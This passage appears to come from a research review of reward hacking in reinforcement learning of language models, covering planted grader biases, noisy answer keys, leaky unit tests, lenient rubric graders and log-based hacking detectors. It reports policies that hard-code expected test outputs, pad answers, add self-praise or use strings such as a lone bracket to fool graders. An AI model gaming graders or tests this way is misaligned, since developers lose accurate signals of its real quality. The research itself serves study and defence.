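| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| HealthBench | Format | | never | |
| VerInstruct | Wording | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
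| VerInstruct | Tone | | never | |

Two of the eight policies never exploited their bias. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of the rewarded behaviors, since few people close a formatting exercise with a blessing or answer a medical question in a rigid template. They expect that the policies would exploit these biases too with longer training, but they have not tested this.

### Which biases does a policy find early?

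Within each dataset, biases with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets. CHERRL concludes that a policy finds a bias sooner if the feature already accompanies good responses, because the policy can adopt the feature without giving up quality.

Their own further experiments support this less than they say. They varied the size of the bonus for two of the biases, wording on HealthBench and format on VerInstruct:

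| Bonus | Wording: odds ratio | Wording: onset | Format: odds ratio | Format: onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 133 | 0.88 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 91 | 0.86 | 301 |
| 1.0 | 0.87 | 70 | 0.95 | 262 |

The paper reports that the relationship between odds ratio and timing holds at all three bonus sizes. But at 0.3 and 1.0, the format bias had a higher odds ratio than the other bias but appeared roughly 190 steps later. The odds ratios also depend on the period measured. For format at a bonus of 0.5, the ratio changes from 0.86 to 1.01 if only the first 30 steps are counted. The two biases come from different datasets, which may explain the mismatch, but then the evidence for the rule is limited to three biases in each of two datasets.

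The odds ratio also leaves out frequency. A feature can be strongly associated with good responses but so rare that GRPO almost never gets a chance to reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) accounted for frequency in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They left the graders unchanged and planted habits in the policy by fine-tuning it on examples in which a small share of the answers were strings known to fool graders, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each string, they multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the grader wrongly accepted it, and called the product *exposure*.

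Some string took over in 12 of the main runs. The first to take over was always the one with the highest exposure, but it was the one the grader accepted most often in only 6 of those runs. The time until a string took over was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure, as if a policy needed a certain number of rewarded examples before it adopted the string. All these takeovers happened on hard problems, where GRPO gives triggers the largest advantage.

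Deng and colleagues also found that policies trained with more samples per prompt began hacking earlier, perhaps because the extra samples gave them more chances to find the trick. Training on easy problems first also made hacking start earlier, possibly because it leaves the hard problems, where right answers are scarce, until the end. In one of their two programming environments, policies could pass by satisfying only the visible example tests. At the start, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass were fairly common and programs with hard-coded expected outputs were much rarer, but the hard-coded programs eventually dominated. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues more generally that vague reward functions only partly explain hacking and that training dynamics also matter.

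### How fast a bias spreads and what it costs

Once a policy in CHERRL had found the planted bias, the feature it rewarded usually spread quickly, rising in frequency by at least 40 percentage points in the next 100 steps. Format was the exception. To find out why, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature 300 times. It succeeded every time with wording, 98.7% of the time with tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% of the time with format, which suggests that format was harder for the model to produce.

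A larger bonus did not make the policy learn the format faster. The format's frequency took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. For wording on HealthBench, however, a larger bonus moved the onset earlier, from step 133 to step 70.

The researchers then tested the finished policies on benchmarks. The first two score columns use the benchmark closest to the training data, which is HealthBench itself for the medical policies and IFBench, an instruction-following test, for the others. Arena-Hard is a general test in which a language model judges the responses.

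| Training | HealthBench policies: HealthBench | VerInstruct policies: IFBench | HealthBench policies: Arena-Hard | VerInstruct policies: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| No planted bias | 47.4 | 33.3 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Wording | 44.4 | 27.3 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Tone | 43.2 | | 10.7 | |
| Format | | 27.3 | | 7.0 |
| Self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 10.5 |

On HealthBench, the wording bias eliminated about two thirds of the gain from clean training, and the tone bias eliminated about nine tenths. The self-praise bias left the policy 6.7 points below its starting score. On IFBench, training with any of the three biases left the policy worse than it was before training.

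On both datasets, self-praise was the last bias the policies found and the most harmful. This resembles the pattern in arithmetic, where a phrase that accompanies right answers spreads easily and lowers accuracy somewhat, while a phrase that conflicts with them is harder to establish but ruins the policy if it spreads. However, a rare trigger that conflicted with quality died out in arithmetic, whereas in CHERRL such a trigger, self-praise, took hold after more than 450 steps. This is probably because a response in CHERRL can earn its full rubric score and then add a sentence of self-praise for the bonus, so self-praise conflicts less with a high rubric score than "python" does with a right answer.

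The policy with the lowest IFBench score, 23.7, had the highest Arena-Hard score of those trained on VerInstruct. The researchers suspect that the learned habits mislead the model that judges Arena-Hard. If so, a benchmark judged by a language model can miss the damage for the same reason the training grader did.

### Finding the onset from training logs

Outside an experiment, nobody has the gold reward or knows the bias. CHERRL introduces an agent that sees only what a developer would have: the step number, the prompt and its rubric, the response, and the overall score. It can read samples from any step, count words and patterns, run its own analysis code, and track its hypotheses. In successful runs, it compared early and late responses, guessed what the trick might be, and then narrowed down when it became common.

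Across the six runs with hacking, its estimates were off by 120 steps in total, mostly in the gradual format run. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 steps in total with the same underlying model, which suggests that the tools and procedure made a difference. With three of Anthropic's models, its total error was between 269 and 420 steps. Simpler monitors that judged a few responses from each of 16 fixed steps raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

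The agent often identified roughly when the hacking began but got its cause wrong. For the tone bias on HealthBench, it placed the onset at step 75, 7 steps late, but described the hack as padding with commentary. It had the complete log of each finished run, so the test doesn't show how early it would have detected the hacking during training. The test also doesn't measure false alarms, because all six runs contained hacking. Including the two policies that never exploited their bias would have helped measure them.

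### From planted biases to natural ones

In both sets of experiments, the same policy trained with the same method could turn out very differently depending on which feature was planted, and the feature's connection with good responses mattered. The experiments are much weaker evidence about how often this happens with graders in ordinary use.

A planted trigger usually works every time, but natural flaws are less consistent. One grader that Lyu and colleagues audited accepted a lone opening bracket as the right answer to 63% of mathematics problems, while the model it was built from accepted it on 13%. In the arithmetic experiments, "python" lost its effect when it worked only half of the time, so a flaw that looks serious when planted may be harmless in a real grader.

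Researchers also choose features that the policy can produce. Lyu and colleagues first searched their untrained policy's responses for 14 kinds of string that fool graders, and found 19 cases in 174,760 responses. Control runs without the fine-tuning showed no exploitation in 300 steps. But they were looking for known strings in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger policy may find tricks that researchers don't know about.

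In CHERRL, the gold reward is a score from a language model, with whatever biases that model has. Two of the researchers scored responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the model's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agreement is fairly close, but the difference is about as large as the gap that marks the onset of hacking. If the policy learned to exploit one of the grader's natural biases, gold and proxy reward would rise together, and the onset measure, which tracks only the planted bonus, would not detect it.

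## What if the policy cannot exploit a consistent error?

The planted biases all rewarded a feature that a policy could add to almost any response. Many ordinary grading errors are just as consistent but depend on the prompt, so a policy can't earn credit from them with a single habit. Gupta and Joshi place these errors between random and exploitable ones, and conclude that they gradually reduce accuracy or do limited harm.

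Suppose a training set contains 1,000 multiplication problems, and 100 of the answer keys are wrong. For 7 × 8, for example, the grader accepts only 54. A policy that multiplies correctly earns a reward on the 900 problems with correct keys. To earn the other 100 rewards, it would have to learn 100 separate wrong answers, because learning to answer 54 to 7 × 8 doesn't help with 6 × 7.

Now suppose that all the answer keys are right, the policy can solve only 900 of the problems, and the grader also accepts any response that ends in "QED". The policy can earn reward on the other 100 by learning to end its responses with "QED", and this works on new problems too.

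Wrong answer keys do more harm if they have a common cause. If all 100 came from someone who forgot to carry, a policy that learned to match them might pick up the faulty method and use it on new problems.

### Wrong answer keys

A wrong key can mislead a policy only if the policy sometimes produces the key's answer. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), Yang, Zhu and colleagues call a wrong key *active* in that case and *inactive* if the policy never produces its answer. When the key is inactive, the grader rejects every response in the group, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

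Inactive keys still reduce the gains from training when data are scarce. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, after replacing some of the keys with strings the model was unlikely to write. Training raised its average score on six benchmarks from 24.8% to 44.5% with 10% of the keys replaced, but only to 36.1% with 50% replaced.

Correct keys partly protect a policy from active wrong ones, because the same parameters serve every prompt. With half of the keys wrong, accuracy on the wrong-key problems at first rose about as fast as on the others, then fell behind. Yang and colleagues prove that, early in training, right answers keep gaining on the keys' wrong answers if the share of wrong keys is below

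$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma\,G_c}{\gamma\,G_c + G_n}$$

$G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on prompts with right and wrong keys, respectively. The factor $\gamma$ measures how much training on a right-key prompt helps the policy find right answers on the other prompts. If $G_c$ and $G_n$ are equal and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the limit is one third. The proof assumes that the policy starts out more likely to give the right answer than the key's wrong one.

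In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as the keys, which probably violate this assumption. Shao and colleagues had already done this in *Spurious Rewards* and reported a score on MATH-500 within 5 points of clean training. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those supposedly wrong keys and found that 8 were right. They then rechecked the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge, and removed 16.4% of the keys because they were right. Some of these problems had several valid answers, but the official key listed only one. In others, the original checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

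With the remaining 12,769 problems, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 1.5 points below clean training when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points below when all of them were. At 50%, the GRPO variants that Zhu and Kang tried did about as well as GRPO and ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training.

When every answer key was wrong, the policy did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It beat the untrained model on a single attempt but scored up to 6.1 points lower when both had several attempts. Its responses were shorter than those of the policy trained on correct keys, averaging 932 tokens instead of 1,343 on the difficult AIME problems.

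This policy did earn rewards from the errors. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, because the wrong keys were answers that the model already tended to give. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. But those answers applied only to the training problems, which is probably why completely wrong keys lowered the benchmark score by only about ten points.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes a tighter version of the loop, in which the policy's most common answer to each problem serves as the key. The policy's accuracy improved at first, then fell rapidly after the keys had become less and less accurate. Excluding the wrong keys from training stabilised performance, so those keys were the main cause of the damage.

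The random keys that made Zhu and Kang's policy worse than the untrained model are harder to explain. They were integers between 1 and 1,000, so they should have been mostly inactive, and Zhu and Kang do not say why they did so much damage. The policy may occasionally have matched a random key by luck. Because GRPO strongly reinforces a lone accepted response, training would then favor whatever guess happened to match.

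#### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang then studied errors made by people. In *Text2SQL* tasks, a model translates a question into a database query, and the grader compares the query's results with those of a reference query. They sampled 600 training questions from BIRD, a widely used dataset, and found errors in 372 of them (62%), which they corrected by hand. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on both versions. The models trained on the original version were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate on a separately corrected test set.

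This is the best evidence that ordinary annotation errors matter, because the errors were natural and the models were much larger than those in the flipping experiments. But each run went through its 600 questions ten times, so the models had many chances to learn individual wrong answer keys. The loss might be smaller with a larger dataset and fewer repetitions.

### Why this does not contradict the tolerance of random flips

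Plesner and colleagues called an imperfect grader good enough, while Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive, but they studied different errors. If a grader flips its verdict on a question 40% of the time, with a new random draw at each visit, a right answer earns 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4, so right answers still earn more on every question. If the answer key is wrong, a right answer earns 0 at every visit, and repetition only reinforces the error. Zhu and Kang argue that random flips are a poor model of the deterministic programs that usually grade mathematics.

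The measured losses from random flips and wrong answer keys are closer than the papers' titles suggest. With 40% of grades flipped, Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500, which is near the lower end of the loss with 50% wrong keys. With 50% flipped, the grades carry no information about any question, but if half the answer keys are wrong, the other half of the questions are still graded accurately.

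### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Weak unit tests also make errors that depend on the prompt. If the tests for one task never try a negative number, they accept every program whose only fault is with negative numbers, but only for that task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measures how such tests affect training. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the design and the decision rule before collecting the data.

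Zhang trained two groups of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct policies on the same 250 MBPP problems. One group trained with the original tests, about three per problem, and the other with about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang ran each condition five times for 400 steps, then scored both groups on new problems using the larger kind of test set.

Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the larger sets. On new problems, the policies trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had set as the limit for a negligible loss.

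The 0.75-point limit was generous because training raised scores on new problems by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss that size would be about a third of the gain. The result rules out a large loss of ability at this scale, but not a substantial loss relative to what the policies learned.

#### Why the error did not grow

About 15% of rewarded programs passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and this share barely changed during training. Zhang inspected all 2,821 of these programs and judged 48% to be truly wrong. Most of the others failed because of defects in the larger test set, such as inputs the task did not allow.

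The wrong programs had no common feature for the policy to learn. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs were different. Zhang also sampled the untrained models on 11 such tasks, and on 9 of them the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained model's false positives as among the trained policy's. Zhang concludes that the tests let through mistakes the model already made, and that training did not teach it new ones.

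Accepted wrong programs also had no advantage over right ones, because both earned the same reward. In about 12% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the larger set. These groups could have made the problem worse, but their share didn't rise.

The hard-coded outputs that took over in Deng and colleagues' runs, by contrast, are a trick that works on every task with visible tests.

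Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and found no growth in either. Six longer runs of 800 steps with each model also showed none, although one model's results varied too much between runs to rule out a modest rise. All the models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer and wrote short programs. A larger model might discover a general trick that these did not.

Because the leaks belong to particular tasks, developers can find them before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set, as a share of those that passed the original tests. The ranking of tasks by this measure correlated at 0.80 with their share of false positives during training. About half of the false positives came from 18 of the 250 tasks.

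### Right answers that the grader rejects

In mathematics, rule-based graders more often reject right answers than accept wrong ones. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that one widely used program had rejected and found that 38.5% were right. They counted an answer as right only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual check of 200 such answers found one mistake.

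The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and notation. For example, the key might write a range as the interval (−∞, −5) while the policy writes k < −5. The list of acceptable variations also includes rounding 1.27% to 1.3%, which a stricter teacher might reject, so the exact percentage depends on what counts as the same answer.

A policy can avoid some of these errors by changing how it formats its answers, for instance by dropping an unnecessary "x =", but it can't avoid them all, because one answer key may use an interval and the next an inequality, and the policy doesn't have access to the key.

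Xu and colleagues measured the harm by training two models with 7 billion parameters on 5,000 hard problems. On average, the grader rejected a right answer in about 20% of responses. Early in training, it marked all eight responses wrong for 50% of the prompts, but all eight were actually wrong for only 35%. The policy therefore learned nothing from the other 15% of prompts, even though each had at least one right answer it could have learned from.

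They then added a small language model to recheck every rejected answer, which made each step take 6% longer. The table compares the final accuracy with and without this check.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with second check | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
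| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

The policies trained with the second check also learned faster. But most of the gain in final accuracy comes from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to check by rule. Without it, the average gain is 0.2 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. The false negatives therefore mainly reduced the policy's accuracy on the kind of problem that the grader misjudged.

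Leaving hard-to-check problems out of training was worse than including them with the faulty grader. Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.6% on HardVerify-Math when trained with them, and 53.0% when trained on a different set of 5,000 problems with easily checked answers.

### What a rubric designer can infer

None of these experiments used rubrics, so applying their results to rubrics is an inference. If the grader misjudges one criterion on one prompt, the effect should resemble that of a wrong answer key or a weak test, but be smaller, because the criterion determines only part of the reward.

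If the grader rejects every correct statement about density in the ice example, the criterion has no effect on the advantages, but the policy can still learn about density from other prompts. Criteria often have no effect even without grader errors. *RuACT* (2026) reports that in 61% of the cases it examined, either no response in the group could meet the criterion or all of them already did.

An error in the criterion itself is more harmful. If the rubric requires the false statement that water is densest at 0 °C, training rewards the policy for making it. Zhu and Kang's results suggest that a policy learns such an error most easily if it already tends to make it. Designers should therefore be careful with criteria written by the policy or a closely related model, because these criteria may contain the policy's own misconceptions.

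The most dangerous errors look specific to one prompt but share a cause with errors on other prompts. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes an underspecified criterion under which the grader gives full credit to a cautious response that never answers the question. If many rubrics contain such criteria, the same evasive answer earns credit on all of them, and the policy can exploit the error. Designers who review grading mistakes should count them and also check whether one way of writing would earn the undeserved credit on many prompts.

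## Do real rubric graders get exploited during training?

Ordinary graders have flaws that nobody introduced on purpose, and a policy can learn to exploit them. The clearest evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained policies on rubrics with a weak grader and with a strong one. The policy trained with the weak grader earned more and more credit for things its responses didn't contain. The strong grader largely prevented this, but the policy still learned to write long answers. When leading models judged those answers without the rubric, they rated them below the answers the policy gave before training.

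### Two graders and a panel

In the main experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. This made four runs, identical except for the subject and the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the runs using the same instructions as the training graders, but had no influence on training.

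Before training, the researchers compared each grader with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 prompts per subject:

| Grader | Subject | Agreement | False positives | False negatives | Estimated J | Estimated share of credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.6 | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.6 | 43% |
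| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 0.8 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 0.8 | 17% |

The error figures are again shares of all verdicts, so the last two columns are rough estimates that depend on how many criteria the responses actually met. The panel's score for the untrained policy suggests that responses met about 25% of the criteria in medicine and 30% in science. Because most criteria were unmet, a grader that wrongly accepted 10% of all criteria was wrong in more than a third of the cases where it gave credit.

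If the weak grader's errors were random, a J of 0.6 would slow learning and, with the small KL penalty in these runs, lower the final quality somewhat, but it would not make quality rise and then fall.

The panel's judgments call for some caution. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. They used macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight and reaches 100 when two graders always agree. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The panel members therefore agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o-mini did, but only about as much as GPT-OSS-120B, so when the panel and GPT-OSS-120B disagree, GPT-OSS-120B is not clearly wrong. The three members may also make the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding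 that nine leading models, used as judges, provide only about two independent votes.

### The exploitation rate

A policy's score can rise because its responses improve or because it collects more undeserved credit. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria, those that the training grader accepted at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these criteria that the panel rejects:

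$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, U_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $U_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Suppose the grader gives the policy's answer about floating ice no credit for density or the lattice at one checkpoint, then credits both at the next. If the panel accepts the statement about density (weight 5) and all three members reject the explanation of the lattice (weight 3), the exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. Requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes the rate a cautious estimate.

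Mahmoud and colleagues measured it on 300 test prompts per subject:

| Grader | Subject | First measurement | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the new credit was undeserved. The grader's score kept rising sharply, while the panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving. The medical result held for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their rates of undeserved credit also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, although the panel scored their responses higher overall.

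The exploitation rate can rise because the grader gives more wrong credits or because it gives fewer right ones. Once a policy has learned what it can, most of its new credits will be errors even if the grader is no worse than before, so a rising rate alone doesn't prove exploitation. The growing gap between the grader's score and the panel's score is stronger evidence.

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger grader reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. Their figures for GPT-OSS-120B are weak evidence that some exploitation remains. About 17% or 18% of this grader's credits were wrong before training, so a steady rate of about 20% during training could come largely from ordinary errors that the policy hadn't learned to cause.

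An outside test supports the main result. Mahmoud and colleagues had a different model, GPT-4.1, grade responses to 1,000 HealthBench prompts using physician-written rubrics. The untrained policy scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak grader reached 0.293 at step 200 but fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450. Each set-up had only one run, so the exact step of the peak could easily shift.

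### What the grader wrongly accepts

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave new credit and the whole panel disagreed. For each case, GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence explaining why the grader was wrong, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three kinds of error. The examples here illustrate each kind using the rubric about ice.

| Kind of failure | Share | Example |
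|---|---|---|
| The response meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | It describes the open lattice but doesn't mention that the lattice takes up more room |
| The grader treats something implied as if the response had stated it | 34.6% | It compares ice to floating wood, and the grader infers the statement about density |
| The grader accepts a related idea or the right general topic | 29.4% | It mentions crystals, and the grader counts this as the lattice |

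The most common specific mistake, accounting for 32.9% of all cases, was accepting a response that met only one of two required conditions. The graders did this despite instructions to reject a criterion unless the response met every part of it.

The proportions barely changed during training and were similar in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that training produces more of the same kinds of failure rather than new ones, and that the failures come from the general difficulty of checking rubrics.

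That conclusion depends on how they sorted the cases. They instructed GPT-5.4 to diagnose only the logic of each failure, leaving out the topic and content. If the policy had learned a stock phrase that fooled the grader on every prompt, the diagnosis would have omitted the phrase, and the case would have ended up in one of the three general kinds. The stable proportions therefore don't rule out that the policy learned a specific trick.

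All three failures reward vague text that stays on topic, which a policy can write for almost any prompt. *MetaRubric* tested whether graders give credit for such text alone. It took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that met the criterion, leaving the general statements around it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In a control test that deleted the general statements instead, the two graders gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Deleting the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate of credit by only 11 points more than deleting the general statements did.

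Other rubric experiments found the same divergence between the grader's score and a stronger reference. In *MetaRubric*'s own training runs with Qwen3-8B, the training reward rose under both graders while the score from a panel of three stronger models declined. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference. By the last 200 steps, about 40% of all criteria on a harder part of HealthBench were credited by GPT-4o-mini but not by the reference. The opposite mistake never exceeded 3.1% at the end of training, so almost all of the disagreement was excess credit.

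Yang and colleagues also report that late in training, the policy's responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and that in science every one reached the length limit. They note that some criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across many rubrics, so a template that satisfies them gets the same credit on every prompt where they appear. Planted biases spread under the same condition, but here the bias came from the criteria and the grader's leniency.

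### Right verdicts on an incomplete rubric

A grader that judges every criterion correctly can still reward a bad answer if the rubric is incomplete. Suppose a response correctly explains that ice is less dense than water and has an open lattice, then adds five paragraphs on shipping routes. It scores 1.0 on the ice rubric because no criterion covers relevance or length. Mahmoud and colleagues separate wrong verdicts from incomplete rubrics. They compare two graders on the same rubric to find wrong verdicts, and compare the same models' judgments with and without the rubric to find what the rubric leaves out.

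They made the second comparison on the medical run with the strong grader. The panel's models compared the trained and untrained policies' responses to 500 prompts. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. The judges without the rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
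|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The overall rating fell more with a weak grader. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B, the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best case, science with the strong grader, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

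However, these judges were instructed to rate conciseness as one of five qualities and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. In effect they had a second rubric, one that a long answer was likely to fail. The comparison shows that two reasonable standards give sharply different ratings to the same responses. It doesn't show which standard patients or doctors would agree with, because no humans took part. The gap was much smaller on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points and the judges with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5% of the prompts where both had a preference, compared with 27.8% on the original prompts.

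#### Why the rubric favours long answers

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the choice of rubric criteria is the cause. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a certain format. Only 8.6% went to things it should avoid, such as false statements, or get right. Listing the facts a good answer includes is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble.

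The changes during training matched the rubric's weights. The share of "contain this" criteria that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria they satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can satisfy those criteria by adding a standard line. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

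Longer responses also contained more false claims. Responses that satisfied more of the "contain this" criteria than others to the same prompt tended to make more claims and more incorrect ones, but the proportion of incorrect claims was about the same. The rubric gave the policy little incentive to leave out doubtful claims. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and they did not test whether adding criteria against padding would fix the problem.

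In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) give some support to the idea that a missing penalty matters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same medical rubrics with five different graders, each of which read the whole rubric and gave a single score. The trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, up from 0.257 before training. The choice of grader therefore changed the score by up to 0.043, about as much as the worst run gained from training (0.039).

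Responses became too long with most of the graders. After training with GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, 97% of the policy's responses reached a limit of 4,000 characters, up from about 4% before. With GPT-4o-mini, responses averaged 3,869 characters. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty, the average dropped to 1,815 and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. They cut responses off at the limit in this test, so the longer ones probably lost points for being unfinished, and their score may understate what they contained.

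#### Rubrics that demand the wrong answer

A rubric can also reward a falsehood. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents reported no prevention trials. One model's rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", treating the absence of evidence as evidence of no effect. A dishonest answer that gave this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence supported no figure scored 36.

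A dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 such questions, depending on which model wrote the rubric. On a subset of 45 questions chosen because they had fooled several models, the rate was at least 36% for every model. The rate was zero with reference rubrics written to reflect exactly what the evidence allowed, so the problem was the generated rubrics, not the questions.

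Qin and colleagues had a strong model read each rubric and write an answer to exploit it, rather than training a policy. Their figures therefore show what a capable policy could exploit, not what a policy would learn to exploit in training. The figures also depend heavily on how one checks for dishonesty. Using three versions of the checker on the same rubrics and answers gave exploitation rates of 33%, 76% and 67% across the 45 questions.

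Sometimes it is unclear whether the grader or the rubric is at fault, as with the underspecified criterion from *MetaRubric*. A patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric was supposed to require the policy to ask where the patient lives, but the policy only mentioned that guidelines differ by region. Giving credit is a grader error if the criterion reads "asks for the patient's location", but it is defensible if the criterion reads "considers the patient's location", in which case the wording is at fault. Clearer criteria therefore remove some apparent grader errors.

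### A signal for when to stop

Measuring the exploitation rate requires three strong models to grade every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no grader at all, only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and calculate how probable those responses are under the same policy with the rubric in view and without it. The *self-internalization gap* is the average difference:

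$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(y) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(y)\right]$$

$\ell^{\text{prompt}}(y)$ is the average log-probability per token of response $y$ when the policy sees only the prompt, and $\ell^{\text{cond}}(y)$ is the same average when it also sees the rubric. If these are −0.8 and −0.5, the gap $\ell^{\text{prompt}}(y) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(y)$ is −0.3. The gap is normally negative because the responses are sampled from the policy that sees the rubric. It approaches zero as the policy learns to respond without the rubric as it would with it. The negative of the gap estimates the per-token KL divergence between the policy's response distributions with and without the rubric.

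The measure works because a policy that can read the rubric writes good answers by the rubric's standard. The panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 on medical prompts when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. The score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training with the weak grader, so the gap measured progress toward a stable target. The gap closes as the policy learns the content that a rubric calls for, and it stops closing if the policy learns to fool the grader instead.

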